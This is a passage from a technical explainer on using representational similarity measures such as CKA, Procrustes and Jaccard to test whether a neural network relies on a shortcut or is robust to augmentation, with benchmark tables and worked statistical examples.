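The table compares these measures on two tests. The output test uses ten models that differ only in their random seed. It measures the rank correlation, across pairs of models, between how similar the two models' representations are and how far apart their predicted class probabilities are. The random-label test uses groups of models trained with different shares of random labels and reports AUPRC, with chance at about 0.29. GraphSAGE is a neural network for graph data, here a set of linked photographs.

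| Test and model | Scaled to norm 1 | Original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Output, GraphSAGE | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Output, BERT | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Output, 18-layer image network | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Random labels, GraphSAGE | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Random labels, BERT | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Random labels, 18-layer image network | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Keeping the scale made the measure useless for predicting GraphSAGE's outputs and lowered its score for the 18-layer network on the augmentation test from 0.71 to 0.58. But it made the measure much better at recognizing BERT models that had memorized labels. Memorization probably changes the size of BERT's representations, since the difference between the two matrices of pairwise distances, which also keeps the scale, scored 0.91 at recognizing these models. The directions of the rows change too, since aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one representation onto the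 other and then compares only those directions, scored 0.99.

The overall scale of a representation doesn't affect a model's predictions, because a readout with weights half as large cancels a representation twice as large. Scale can still reflect how the model was trained, but how useful that is to the engineer depends on how closely she can match her reference models' training to the candidate's. If the candidate was trained with stronger weight decay, its activations may be smaller for a reason unrelated to shortcuts or noise. In a diagnosis, she usually doesn't know the candidate's training settings, so normalizing the scale is usually safer.

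Klabunde and colleagues leave the effect of preprocessing as an open question and did not test other preprocessing steps or settings for each measure. Jaccard similarity with k = 50, for example, may not do as well as with k = 10.

### How CKA reacts to outliers and harmless shifts

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a centered representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a share ρ of the rows in place and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

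ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √PR

Here m is the average of the rows that stayed in place, and E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all rows. PR is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal components. It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to the number of neurons, when the variance is the same in every direction.

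The extreme case is a single outlier. Moving one row away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/N. If there are 5,000 pictures, the participation ratio is 100, and the outlier's original row had average length, the limit is 10/4,999, or about 0.002, so two representations that agree on all but one picture would look unrelated.

CKA gets near this limit only when the outlier is extreme. A rough calculation with the same numbers suggests that the picture would have to move about 22 times the typical row length before CKA fell to around 0.7. Outliers can also raise the score. Davari and colleagues cite work which found that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA scores between the later layers of very large networks.

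Switching to Procrustes would not help, because in the same example its nuclear norm would fall to about 0.014, which is also close to "unrelated". RSA is much less sensitive, because the outlier is part of only 4,999 of the 12.5 million pairs and can only change their ranks. With Jaccard similarity, the outlier affects only its own list of neighbours and the lists it appears in. An engineer who uses CKA can guard against outliers by checking the lengths of the centered rows and repeating the comparison without the longest few.

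The theorem's second consequence matters more for diagnosis. Davari and colleagues show that when a flat boundary separates two classes in a representation, one can move a whole class any distance along the boundary without changing the boundary or the margin on either side. The same readout still makes the same predictions, but CKA between the original and altered representations falls. For a representation with two equally large classes and eleven uncorrelated features of equal strength, one of which is the class, the formula gives a limit of √11/11, or about 0.30, as the distance grows. Low CKA with every reference model is therefore not enough to conclude that the candidate uses a different feature.

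They also describe an optimization procedure that raises or lowers CKA while barely changing a network's behaviour. Ordinary training does not optimize for a particular CKA score, but a developer who knew that an auditor would rely on CKA could train a model to get the desired one. CKA is therefore better suited to engineers checking their own models than to auditors checking somebody else's.

### How a small sample inflates CKA

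CKA also gives high scores to unrelated representations if they have many neurons and few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The correct answer is always 0, but the ordinary score rose steadily with the number of columns. An approximation they quote explains why. For random representations of N inputs with P₁ and P₂ neurons,

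CKA ≈ √[ P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) · P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) ]

In their set-up, this is about 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 columns and 0.71 with 250,000 columns. It approaches 1 when both matrices have far more columns than rows.

The formula gives a bias of 0.09 for the benchmark's 5,000 pictures and 512 neurons, and 0.47 for its 872 film-review sentences and 768 neurons. Trained representations should show less bias, because their variance lies mostly in a few directions. A similar derivation suggests replacing the number of neurons with the participation ratio. With a ratio of 20, the film-review figure drops to about 0.02. This smaller bias still varies between pairs of models, and it raises the score more for a candidate that spreads its variance over more directions than the reference models do.

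The error comes from the diagonal of the matrix of dot products. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a row with itself, so it is always positive, and the diagonals of any two models agree to some extent. With many neurons and few inputs, random rows are nearly orthogonal, so the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the diagonal and any two such matrices look alike.

The corrected estimator removes it. Let K be the matrix of dot products between the N rows, with its diagonal set to 0. Each entry off the diagonal becomes

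K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(N − 2) − (sum of column j)/(N − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((N − 1)(N − 2))

and the diagonal stays at 0. With L̃ computed in the same way for the second model, the corrected score is

CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²)

The corrected score can range from −1 to 1 and stayed near 0 for all the random matrices. Kornblith and colleagues had already added this correction to an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers kept publishing results with the uncorrected score.

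Their second experiment shows how the bias can lead to a wrong conclusion with real data. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures, 720 for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG). They then shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA hardly changed for fMRI and did not change for MEG. The corrected score was 0 for shuffled data. With the rows in the right order, it was small but positive for fMRI and 0 for MEG. Only the corrected score showed the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later ones.

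The shuffle is worth copying because it works with every measure that compares matching rows and takes one extra line of code. If the engineer shuffles the candidate's rows a few hundred times and recomputes the score each time, she gets the range to expect when there is no relationship. However, any two classifiers trained on the same classes will probably score as more similar than this, whatever features they use. The range of scores between reference models of the same group is more informative, because it shows how much two models differ when only the random seed changes.

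The correction removes the bias, but estimates from a small sample are still imprecise. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. A version of CKA that compares only very close inputs needed 30,000, because it depends more on individual images. Jaccard similarity is also local, so it may need more images than linear CKA. With only a few thousand images, a researcher can use the bootstrap to check how stable the scores are.

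### What a high score implies about behaviour

Linear CKA can also be interpreted as the average similarity between the predictions of simple readouts from two models. Suppose each input has a random numerical label, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and z is the vector of these labels. A simple readout weights each neuron by how strongly it varies with the labels, so the first model's readout has weights Xᵀz and predictions XXᵀz. The second model's predictions are YYᵀz. The average dot product between the two sets of predictions is ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the product of their root-mean-square sizes gives CKA.

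CKA is thus the agreement between two models' simple readouts, averaged over all possible labellings. The engineer cares about only one or two of these labellings, and two models can disagree completely about the shortcut even when their CKA is high. For example, the class model and the model with the extra half-strength colour neuron agree almost perfectly on average. But when the labels are the dot colours, the class model's readout predicts 0 for every picture, while the other model's readout gets every colour right.

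In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested how well the measures track behaviour. They compared 19 image models on 20 datasets, ranging from stylized and silhouetted versions of ImageNet pictures to new tasks such as recognizing flowers. On each dataset, they trained a linear readout for every model and measured how similar the models' predictions and errors were. They then correlated this behavioural similarity with the similarity of the models' representations, taken mostly from the last hidden layer.

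| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

This ranking matches the argument about what a measure should ignore. CCA and regression allow the most flexible fit and do worst. Bo and colleagues found that regression could predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's, even though the two networks behave nothing alike.

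Ding and colleagues found almost no such relationship for robustness to image corruption, probably because their networks differed only in their random seed, while Bo and colleagues included very different architectures and untrained networks. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models especially well, with a gap of 3.73 standard deviations between same-group and different-group scores, compared with 0.57 for CCA. Part of the 0.70 may therefore reflect this easy distinction. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at coarse differences and did not fully explore finer ones. Two models of the same design, one of which relies on a dot, differ far less than a trained and an untrained network.

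### A default set

No similarity measure did best in every setting. Klabunde and colleagues ranked all 24 measures for every combination of test, dataset and architecture. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity did best overall on images, and neighbourhood measures in general did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains, while RSA and singular-value CCA did not stand out. The alignment, pairwise-similarity and neighbourhood families outperformed the canonical correlation, topological and summary-statistic families.

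The ranking also depends on the engineer's goal. If she wants to predict how much two models' outputs differ, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for images, RSA for graphs and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is much like CKA but uses centered Euclidean distances between rows instead of dot products. The overall ranks average over six tests, only two of which concern shortcuts and augmentation.

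A reasonable default is to use orthogonal Procrustes, bias-corrected linear CKA and Jaccard similarity with k = 10. Procrustes and CKA have been the best at tracking differences in behaviour, and comparing their results shows whether lower-variance directions matter. Jaccard similarity captures fine structure that the other two largely miss, and it is less sensitive to outliers. All three are fast to compute and ignore rotation and overall scale, which seems right given the readout argument. The benchmark ranked the original implementation of CKA, so its ranks may not carry over exactly to the corrected version. For language models, distance correlation is a sensible fourth measure.

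She should settle on this set before she computes any score for the candidate, because with 24 measures available, at least one will probably support whichever answer she expects. She should also test each measure on her own reference models and drop any that fails to separate them. If the remaining measures put the candidate in different groups, she should report the disagreement, because averaging measures that have different scales and miss different things would hide it.

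## Deciding whether a model relies on a shortcut

To check whether a measure separates the groups in her own reference models, the engineer needs a score for how reliably it rates two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. Klabunde and colleagues use two such scores, the conformity rate and AUPRC. The same measure can do well on one and poorly on the other, which matters when she has only one candidate to judge.

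### The conformity rate and AUPRC

The conformity rate is the share of comparisons in which an anchor model is at least as similar to a model from its own group as to one from a different group. With three groups of five models, each of the 15 models is the anchor in 4 × 10 = 40 comparisons, which makes 600 in all. If the similarities were random numbers, half of the comparisons would meet this condition, so the chance level is 0.5 for any number of groups.

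To compute AUPRC, she sorts all pairs of models from most to least similar and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pairs so far whose two models belong to the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs seen so far. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at the positions of the same-group pairs.

An invented example has two groups of two models, A1 and A2, and B1 and B2.

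| Rank | Pair | Similarity | Same group? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 and A2 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | A1 and B1 | 0.8 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | B1 and B2 | 0.7 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | A2 and B2 | 0.5 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | A1 and B2 | 0.4 | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | A2 and B1 | 0.3 | no | 2/6 |

The AUPRC is the average of 1 and 2/3, or about 0.83. Only one of the eight comparisons for the conformity rate fails, because B1 is more similar to A1 than to its groupmate B2. The rate is therefore 7/8, or about 0.88.

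The chance level of AUPRC is usually taken to be the share of same-group pairs among all pairs, because precision stays close to that share when the pairs are in random order. This share is 30/105, or about 0.29, for three groups of five, and 20/45, or about 0.44, for two groups of five. An AUPRC of 0.45 is above chance with three groups but about at chance with two. With so few pairs, the average AUPRC over all random orders is slightly higher than the share, about 0.31 and 0.49 respectively, so a score just above the share does not show that the model does better than chance.

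Klabunde and colleagues added AUPRC because the ratio of different-group to same-group pairs can bias the conformity rate. But the conformity rate has an advantage for diagnosis because it compares two similarities only when they involve the same model, as the engineer does when she asks which group her candidate is closer to. AUPRC ranks all pairs together, so it can fall just because one group is more tightly clustered than another, even if every model is closest to its own group.

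Conformity rate and AUPRC can rank similarity measures differently, as two idealized cases with three groups of five models show. In the first, the measure separates the core models perfectly from the rest but can't distinguish models with a shortcut rate of 75% from models with a rate of 100%. Its conformity rate is about 0.83 and its AUPRC is about 0.55. In the second, two groups are tightly clustered, but the members of the third resemble one another less than they resemble models outside their group. The conformity rate is 0.67 and the AUPRC is 0.75. The first measure has the lower AUPRC but would be more useful for finding out whether a candidate relies on the shortcut.

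### What the benchmark found

The shortcut test was easy for image models. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, orthogonal Procrustes had an AUPRC of 1.00 on six of the seven architectures and 0.99 on the seventh, the large vision Transformer ViT-L/32. Linear CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity also scored 1.00 on those six, but only 0.87, 0.72 and 0.90 on ViT-L/32. On the 18-layer network, 15 of the 24 measures scored at least 0.99, so an engineer with a similar network can choose almost any popular measure.

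Singular-value CCA was an exception, with scores between 0.28 and 0.68, possibly because it weights every direction it keeps equally, so many low-variance directions can outweigh the few that separate the classes. Projection-weighted CCA, which weights directions unequally, did better, scoring between 0.65 and 1.00. One of the summary statistics, the difference in magnitude (the length of the average row), scored only between 0.23 and 0.53.

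These high scores come from a favourable set-up. With random dots, the groups differ in their predictions, so counting how often two models predict the same class might also have separated the groups. The engineer should compute this count for her own reference models, because a similarity measure that separates them no better than the count adds nothing.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Procrustes, CKA and Jaccard similarity again scored 1.00 on all five convolutional networks, but none of the 24 measures exceeded 0.79 on ViT-L/32. Variation between training runs may be the cause. In a separate test, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models of each architecture that differed only in their seed, and correlated each pair's similarity with its difference in accuracy. For Procrustes, the rank correlation was 0.88 on ViT-L/32 and between −0.31 and 0.44 on the other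 six architectures. The high correlation would make sense if some ViT-L/32 runs had turned out much worse than others, in which case models in the same shortcut group would also differ a lot from each other.

The measures gave weaker results on language models. For BERT on film reviews, Jaccard similarity and the two other neighbourhood measures tied for the highest AUPRC, 0.64. Fourteen measures, including CKA, scored below 0.40. The results for SmolLM2 were much better. Procrustes separated its groups perfectly on sentence pairs, and the best score on film reviews was 0.88, from singular-value CCA, which had done badly on photographs.

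Results for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their features and links, ranged from perfect to close to chance. On Flickr, the set of linked photographs, many measures scored 1.00 for GraphSAGE. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the same data, Jaccard similarity also scored 1.00, but CKA scored 0.28, no better than a random order. For P-GNN, an architecture that uses a node's position, no measure exceeded 0.43 on Cora, a network of 2,708 documents linked by citations.

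The measures may have scored low on Cora because the groups of models hardly differed in what they used, in which case a good measure should find little difference. The planted shortcut affected accuracy least on this dataset, probably because the models could easily fit the training labels without it. However, second-order cosine similarity, one of the neighbourhood measures, still scored 0.91 on Cora for the GraphSAGE architecture.

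The table gives AUPRC first and the conformity rate second. The last column is the highest AUPRC of any of the 24 measures.

| Data and model | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard | Highest AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, 18-layer network | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet subset, ViT-L/32 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-L/32 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.79 |
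| Film reviews, BERT | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Film reviews, SmolLM2 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Sentence pairs, ALBERT | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sentence pairs, SmolLM2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flickr, GraphSAGE | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 1.00 |
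| Flickr, GCN | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cora, P-GNN | 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.43 |

For sentence pairs, CKA had a slightly higher AUPRC on ALBERT (0.63) than on BERT (0.59), but the conformity rates favor BERT. A BERT model was more similar to its groupmate than to an outsider in 88% of comparisons, against 64% for ALBERT, where 50% is chance. CKA is therefore much more useful on BERT when an engineer has only one candidate model.

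For BERT on film reviews, Jaccard's scores of 0.64 and 0.87 resemble the idealized case in which a measure confuses two of the three groups. The two most similar groups had shortcut rates of 88.9% and 100%, so they are the pair it is most likely to have confused. If so, Jaccard would be better at detecting reliance on the shortcut than its AUPRC suggests. The published totals can't confirm this, but the benchmark's models are public, so anyone who plans to use BERT can check which groups the measure confuses.

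### Why language models are harder

Part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark built its BERT groups. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned different pretrained checkpoints, which other researchers had produced with different random seeds. They varied the checkpoints because changing only the fine-tuning seed affects BERT very little, which would have made models of the same group trivially easy to match. Two BERT models from the same group therefore differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and this difference can hide the effect of the shortcut.

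SmolLM2 fits this explanation, because all its models started from the same checkpoint and most measures separated its groups better. But a shared checkpoint isn't the whole explanation, because the ALBERT models also had one and their groups were poorly separated on sentence pairs. SmolLM2's shortcut also differed. It was the answer itself, written into the prompt, which a model can copy, whereas BERT and ALBERT had to learn the meaning of a new token at the start of the text during fine-tuning. SmolLM2's fine-tuning also lasted only 500 steps of 16 examples each, so the models in a group had little time to diverge.

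The number of classes probably matters too. When a model sorts photographs into 100 classes, the differences between class means can span up to 99 dimensions of its representation, so relying on the dot instead of the object changes much of that representation. Film reviews have only two classes, whose means differ along a single direction. The rest of the representation can still reflect a sentence's topic, length or style, which BERT learned to represent before it encountered the shortcut.

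If the engineer knows which checkpoint her candidate started from, she should fine-tune all her reference models from it, which removes a source of variation that the BERT tests included. If she doesn't know, she should use references from several checkpoints, and the BERT results are a more realistic guide than the SmolLM2 results.

### From groups of models to one candidate

The benchmark scores measures on whole groups and has no test for a single candidate, but a simple argument about ranks provides one. Suppose the engineer has five core models and five shortcut models as references. She computes her candidate's similarity to each, averages within each group, and takes the difference:

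gap = mean similarity to the shortcut models − mean similarity to the core models

She needs to know what gaps are normal before she can reach a verdict from a positive one, so she computes the same gap for every reference model. She leaves each model out of its own group's average, because its similarity to itself is always perfect. All numbers in the following table are invented.

| Model | Mean similarity to shortcut models | Mean similarity to core models | Gap |
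|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Shortcut 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Shortcut 3 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Shortcut 4 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Core 1 | 0.52 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| Core 2 | 0.54 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| Core 3 | 0.54 | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| Core 4 | 0.51 | 0.81 | −0.30 |
| Core 5 | 0.55 | 0.77 | −0.22 |

Could the candidate be just another core model? If it came from the same training process as the five core references, its gap would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking of six gaps. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this high under that assumption, is

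p = (1 + number of core references with a gap at least as high) / (1 + number of core references)

No core reference has a gap as high as 0.21, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. To test whether the candidate could be another shortcut model, she counts the shortcut references with a gap of 0.21 or lower. There is one, with a gap of 0.19, so p is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The candidate looks like a shortcut model and unlike a core model, but the evidence falls short of the usual 5% threshold because, with five reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, however extreme the candidate is. A p-value of 0.05 requires 19 references, since 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05, and 0.01 requires 99. Only the group being ruled out needs this many, so 19 core models and five shortcut models are enough to reject the assumption that the candidate is a core model at the 5% level.

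The argument is slightly approximate because the candidate's averages cover five models in each group, while a reference model's average over its own group covers only four. Treating the candidate as a sixth member of the core group when computing the core gaps makes the test exact, because each of the six models is then compared with the five others and with the same five shortcut models.

If an analyst plans to accept a positive result from any of the three default measures, she has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the significance threshold by three corrects for this, but raises the number of references needed from 19 to 59. Choosing one measure in advance for the decision, and using the other two only as checks, avoids the need for the extra references.

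False alarms also add up when she screens many models. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates rely on the dot and the test catches all of them. At the 5% level, it will also flag four or five of the other 90, so almost a third of the flagged models don't rely on the dot. A flag is therefore a reason to test the model directly.

### Why 105 pairs are not 105 observations

Treating each similarity as a separate observation can make the p-value misleadingly small. In the invented example, suppose the candidate's similarities are 0.74, 0.71, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.75 with the shortcut models and 0.52, 0.55, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.51 with the core models. An ordinary t-test on these ten numbers gives a p-value of about one in a million.

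However, this p-value shows only that this particular candidate is closer to one set of models than to the other. It doesn't show how much the gap varies between training runs, because all ten similarities involve the same candidate. If an unlucky seed had made that candidate unusual, all ten would be affected.

The 105 pairs in the benchmark have the same problem, since each of the 15 models appears in 14 of them. If one training run goes wrong, 14 similarities change together. Suppose that each similarity is the sum of two contributions, one from each model in the pair, and that these contributions vary between models with variance v. The average over the ten pairs in a group of five then has a variance of 0.8v. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a variance of 0.2v, and therefore a standard error half as large as it should be.

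Klabunde and colleagues report significance levels for their correlations with accuracy and outputs, but not for AUPRC. An engineer can get a p-value for AUPRC on her own reference models by shuffling their group labels and recomputing AUPRC each time. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so if the true division has the highest AUPRC, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Ten reference models can therefore be enough to show that a measure separates two groups, even though they are too few to reach a verdict on one candidate at the 5% level.

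Resampling the comparison inputs doesn't measure how much models vary with their seeds, because every resample uses the same trained models. Measuring that variation requires more training runs.

### When the verdict is wrong

The rank test assumes that the candidate belongs to one of the two groups. Suppose a second candidate has a mean similarity of 0.33 to the shortcut models and 0.36 to the core models (again, invented numbers). Its gap is −0.03, above every core reference's and below every shortcut reference's, so both p-values are 1/6, the minimum. Someone who tested only whether it was a core model would count this as evidence for the shortcut, although the candidate is slightly closer to the core models.

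To avoid this mistake, she should also look at the similarities themselves. Every reference model in the table has a mean similarity of at least 0.74 to its own group, while the second candidate doesn't exceed 0.36 with either group. It may rely on a shortcut that she didn't plant, or it may differ for a harmless reason, such as longer training, a different architecture or the kind of shift that lowers CKA without changing any prediction. She can conclude only that her reference models don't represent this candidate.

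A shortcut that the researcher didn't plant is harder to notice if her core models also rely on it. For example, core models trained on ordinary photographs of cows with randomly coloured dots wouldn't rely on the dots, but they may well have learned to recognize grass. A candidate that relies on grass would then match them closely. She could correctly conclude that the candidate doesn't rely on the dot, but not that it uses no shortcut. To test for grass, she would need core models trained on data in which grass and cows aren't correlated.

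Partial reliance causes a different problem. In the neural-collapse calculation, a candidate that follows the dot on a random share q of the pictures had a CKA of (1 − q)² with the core model. Its CKA with a pure shortcut model is q², so

gap = q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1

The gap rises steadily from −1 to 1 as reliance increases, so it is a reasonable scale. But at q = 0.5 the candidate has a CKA of only 0.25 with each group, so its similarities resemble those of a model that belongs to neither. It can therefore be hard to distinguish a half-reliant candidate from one with an entirely different shortcut.

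Reference models with intermediate reliance on the shortcut help to identify a half-reliant candidate, which should resemble them more than it resembles either extreme. It is better to group the reference models by how much accuracy they lose when the dots become random than by their shortcut rate, because the same rate can have very different effects. Klabunde and colleagues found that GraphSAGE was very sensitive to the planted shortcut, while other graph networks seemed more robust. Their benchmark offers little guidance on intermediate reliance because it dropped the image models with shortcut rates of 25% and 50%.

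The test also loses power if the members of a group differ widely. Models trained identically can still rely on a shortcut to different degrees, as Ding and colleagues found with 100 BERT models. If the core references varied as much as those models, their gaps would spread out, and few candidates would be extreme enough for the test to reject. A large p-value would then reflect poor references, so it wouldn't be evidence that the candidate is a core model.

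A candidate's mean similarity to the shortcut models can hide large differences between the individual values. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.54, which isn't close to any of them. If the values cluster like this, the group of shortcut models probably contains two kinds of model. The engineer should split the group or train more models before she computes the candidate's scores, because removing reference models afterwards would let her get almost any verdict she wants.

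### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Many suspected shortcuts in real data are harder to control than a dot. A network that diagnoses disease from a chest X-ray may use features related to the patient's sex, and an engineer can't add or remove these at random. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) control the training data instead. They train a baseline model on data in which the diagnosis is about equally common in both sexes, while the model under test learns from data that may be unbalanced. An engineer could train core references on balanced data and shortcut references on strongly unbalanced data.

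They also train a third model on the balanced data to predict sex instead of the diagnosis. Like the colour model in the four-image example, it shows what a network looks like when it uses only the suspected feature. Its usefulness as a reference depends on how well a network can recognize that feature. Their models predicted sex or gender with 98% accuracy from photographs of faces, 89 to 92% from chest X-rays (depending on the architecture) and 79% from brain scans.

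Achara and colleagues compare which regions of an image matter to each model, not the models' representations. The tested model most resembled the sex predictor when the training data offered the strongest shortcut, and resembled it less as the data became more balanced. This supports the idea that comparing a model with reference models can reveal how much it relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't show that CKA or Procrustes would reveal this on the same models.

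Their p-values also differ in meaning from those of the rank test. They shuffle the image regions 10,000 times to check whether two models agree on the important regions more than chance would predict. A small p-value means that the two models agree, not that a candidate differs from other models with the same training. They address variation among such models separately by repeating the analysis with different seeds.

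Achara and colleagues cite a study of medical images by Boland and colleagues (2024) as an example of what can be learned by comparing a baseline with a shortcut-trained model. The study examined the layer at which different models learn a task. Achara and colleagues object that comparing representations doesn't show which part of an image is responsible. This is a minor drawback for an engineer who already suspects a particular feature. It is more serious when the candidate model resembles neither the baseline nor the shortcut-trained models, because the low similarity doesn't indicate what to look for.

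Ding and colleagues' BERT experiment comes closer to testing representational similarity on a shortcut that nobody planted. The correlations it found were moderate, which is enough to decide which models to examine first, but judging a single model from them would often give the wrong answer.

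## Deciding whether a model has become robust to an augmentation

An engineer who wants to know whether a model is robust to noise can examine its representations in two ways. She can compare them with those of reference models on clean images, which suggests how much noise the model's training included. She can also compare the model's own representations of clean and noisy versions of the same images, which measures its invariance to noise. Neither comparison measures robustness, which depends on whether the model's predictions stay correct on noisy images.

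### What the benchmark found

Training with noise can change how a model represents clean photographs because noise destroys some features more than others. In a grainy photograph of a cow, the fine texture disappears but the outline survives, so a model trained on grainy photographs probably learns to rely more on outlines. A clean photograph contains both texture and outlines, and two models that weight them differently will represent it differently.

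Klabunde and colleagues tested whether similarity measures can detect such effects, using a different augmentation for each kind of data. They added random noise to photographs. For graph networks, they deleted 20% or 80% of the links, making a new random selection in each pass through the training data. For text, they replaced words with synonyms, swapped and deleted words, and inserted synonyms at random positions. They altered the text this harshly because BERT had proved highly robust to typos, synonyms and changed capitalization.

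The table shows AUPRC for several of these models. GAT is a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The paper network links 169,343 computer-science papers by citation. The chance level depends on whether the test had two or three groups of models.

| Data and model | Chance | Procrustes | CKA | RSA | Jaccard | Highest of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, 18-layer network | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
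| Cora, GCN | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Flickr, GraphSAGE | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Flickr, GAT | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Paper network, GraphSAGE | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Sentence pairs, ALBERT | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

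No measure did well in every case. RSA was the best of all 24 measures on the 18-layer image network but one of the weaker ones on Cora. On that image network, Procrustes separated the shortcut groups perfectly but scored only 0.71 for the noise groups. Results also depended on the architecture, even with the same data. On Flickr, representation topology divergence separated the GraphSAGE groups perfectly, while no measure exceeded 0.62 for GAT.

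Some measures that ignore the strength of a direction did surprisingly well on the image network. The eigenspace overlap score, which compares only the directions that two representations span, scored 0.93, and linear regression scored 0.94. Singular-value CCA, which discards the weakest directions, scored 0.40. Noise training may therefore have changed mainly weak features in this network. The pattern didn't hold for graphs, where the eigenspace overlap score ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

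The overall scale of a representation can also carry information about augmentation. On the paper network, Procrustes scored between 0.72 and 0.74 for the three architectures, while the version that keeps the scale scored 1.00 for all three. On the image network, the version that keeps the scale scored lower than Procrustes.

BERT's top scores on the two tasks were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.62, but the conformity rates differed. On sentence pairs, CKA rated a model as more similar to its groupmate than to an outsider in 87% of comparisons. On film reviews it did so in only 68%, where chance is 50%, although its AUPRC was higher there. An engineer with a single BERT candidate is therefore much more likely to place it correctly on the sentence-pair task. The classification token is also the better choice, because averaging over all tokens lowered CKA's AUPRC on sentence pairs from 0.48 to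 0.34.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that augmentation particularly affects the uniformity of BERT's representations, meaning how evenly the rows spread over a sphere. The difference in uniformity did have the highest AUPRC on sentence pairs, but it scored 0.33 on film reviews, which is below chance. The effect may therefore be specific to one task or to how the groups were chosen.

ALBERT on film reviews is a useful negative control. Klabunde and colleagues excluded it from the test because the groups' accuracies did not differ, but still published the scores. With the classification token, no measure exceeded 0.45, barely above the nominal chance level of 0.44. With the mean of all tokens, projection-weighted CCA scored 0.71, but no other measure exceeded 0.43. If augmentation had no effect on these models, scores near chance are correct and the 0.71 is a false alarm, which is a risk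 when there are 24 measures to choose from.

### What a match with augmented references means

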